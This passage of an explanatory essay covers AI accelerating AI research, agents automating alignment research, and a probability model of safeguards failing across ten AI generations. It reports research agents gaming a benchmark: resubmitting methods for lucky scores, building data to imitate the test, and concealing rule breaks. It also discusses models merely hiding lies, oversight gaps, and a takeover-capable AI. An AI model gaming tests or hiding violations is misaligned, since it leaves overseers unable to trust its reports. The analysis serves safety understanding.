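For example, if *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *c* rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and progress speeds up. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone has been well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close AI is to the threshold. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that each additional point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive to keep up with the growing difficulty. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been around 9 per cent per point. At that rate, productivity would rise about 2.4-fold over ten points, but it would need to rise about 4-fold. With no more people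 or chips, the pace of progress would therefore fall to about 60 per cent of where it started.

This is a rough estimate based on how much AI engineers say AI helps them, and the gain per point has been increasing. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but they list several things that might prevent it. Experiments need computing power, training needs good data, and AI may remain poor at choosing which ideas to test. AI might also improve quickly at narrow research tasks without becoming much better at anything else. The companies have much of the information that would settle this, such as the share of their technical advances that AI produced, but they have not published it.

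The start of such a process might not be obvious either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) introduces a number like the one epidemiologists use to describe how a disease spreads. When it is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one, just as an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. An epidemic can begin while there are still few cases, and AI research could pass the threshold before anyone notices faster progress. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, because companies can speed it up just by spending more.

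Another paper from September 2026, by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others, includes some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Notably, senior people at competing AI companies co-wrote it, though the trends could break before then. On the present evidence, AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet enough for the process to sustain itself.

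### Automated safety research

The same tools could also speed up safety work, and some evidence now supports this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common faults to reduce in other models. These included deception, flattery, inventing facts and obeying harmful requests hidden in a jailbreak. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the research literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and sharing their results.

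The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, while mostly preserving the models' general abilities. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the improved models did better on almost every fault.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck.

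The agents also cheated occasionally. Monitoring software found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test, or concealed that they had broken a rule.

Chen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that AI can help make AI safe. The experiment is still an advance, because a few years ago nobody could have handed this work to a machine. But this kind of safety research is also the easiest to automate. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public tests, so an agent could check whether each change had helped and try again. They avoided tasks whose answers people would have to judge, since an agent's mistakes could then pass unnoticed.

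Chan, Padarath and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its results are harder to interpret (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). If an agent makes a model better at programming, the model completes more programs and its score goes up. But a model that appears more honest after an agent's changes may really be more honest or may just be better at hiding its lies. A faster agent can run more experiments of both kinds, but it learns less from each safety experiment.

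Automation also affects supervision. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents may widen it by producing more code and experiments than people can review, and a company that employs fewer researchers will have fewer people who know its systems well enough to spot a mistake. But agents also leave detailed records, and a company can monitor an agent's every action, which no human employee would tolerate. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies measure whether AI is helping their safety researchers as much as it helps everyone else. If it isn't, a company could give the safety team more staff or slow the other work.

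Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. They accept that AI could help people see what is wrong inside a model. But they argue that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus replies that AI might become useful for this research before it becomes dangerous. The August experiment supports his view for faults people can already measure. It provides little evidence about whether an AI would seize power if it could, because no safe test for that exists.

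### Ten generations of safeguards

Much depends on what developers learn from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose they build ten more generations, and each generation's safeguards have a 95 per cent chance of holding. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent would require each generation's safeguards to have about a 99.5 per cent chance of holding.

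These numbers are invented, and small changes in the assumptions make a large difference.

| Assumption | Chance that all ten generations hold |
|---|---|
| Each has a 5 per cent chance of failure | 60 per cent |
| The chance of failure starts at 5 per cent and halves each time | 90 per cent |
| It starts at 5 per cent and falls by a fifth each time | 80 per cent |
| It starts at 5 per cent and rises by a fifth each time | 24 per cent |

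Most of the danger comes in the first few generations if developers learn quickly, but in the last few if capability grows faster than their understanding. Failures in the last few generations are also likely to do the most harm.

The calculation also treats every failure as equally bad. If people could survive a failure in any of the first seven generations, only the safeguards on the last three would have to hold. At 95 per cent each, the chance that all three hold is 86 per cent. Developers might even learn from the early failures what to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to using 95 per cent for the last three, since developers would have measured it on weaker systems.

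Failures may not be independent either, which makes things worse within a single generation. Suppose each generation has two layers of protection, each of which fails 22 per cent of the time. If the layers fail independently, both fail in about 5 per cent of cases, which gives roughly the 95 per cent in the example. If they share the same weakness, both fail whenever one does, and the chance that all ten generations hold drops from about 60 per cent to 8 per cent.

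Between generations, a shared weakness can have the opposite effect. Suppose all ten generations use the same method, which has a 5 per cent chance of having a flaw that defeats it every time. The method then either fails in the first generation or holds in all ten, so the chance that it holds in all ten is 95 per cent. If it held in the first, people could trust it for the rest.

Yudkowsky and Soares fear a flaw that appears only in the tenth generation, when the AI is strong enough to take over. Suppose people initially put the chance of such a flaw at 50 per cent. If the flaw would give no sign in the first nine generations, nine successes are no evidence against it, and the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. But if it had a 30 per cent chance of causing a visible failure in each earlier generation, the chance of seeing no failures in all nine would be 0.7^9, or about 4 per cent. After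 nine generations without a failure, people could then lower their estimate from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Barak's view is closer to the second case, and Yudkowsky and Soares's is closer to the first. The evidence from the models of 2026 is mixed. Their failures support Barak's belief that dangerous tendencies show up early, but developers have yet to show they can remove those tendencies and not just the signs of them.
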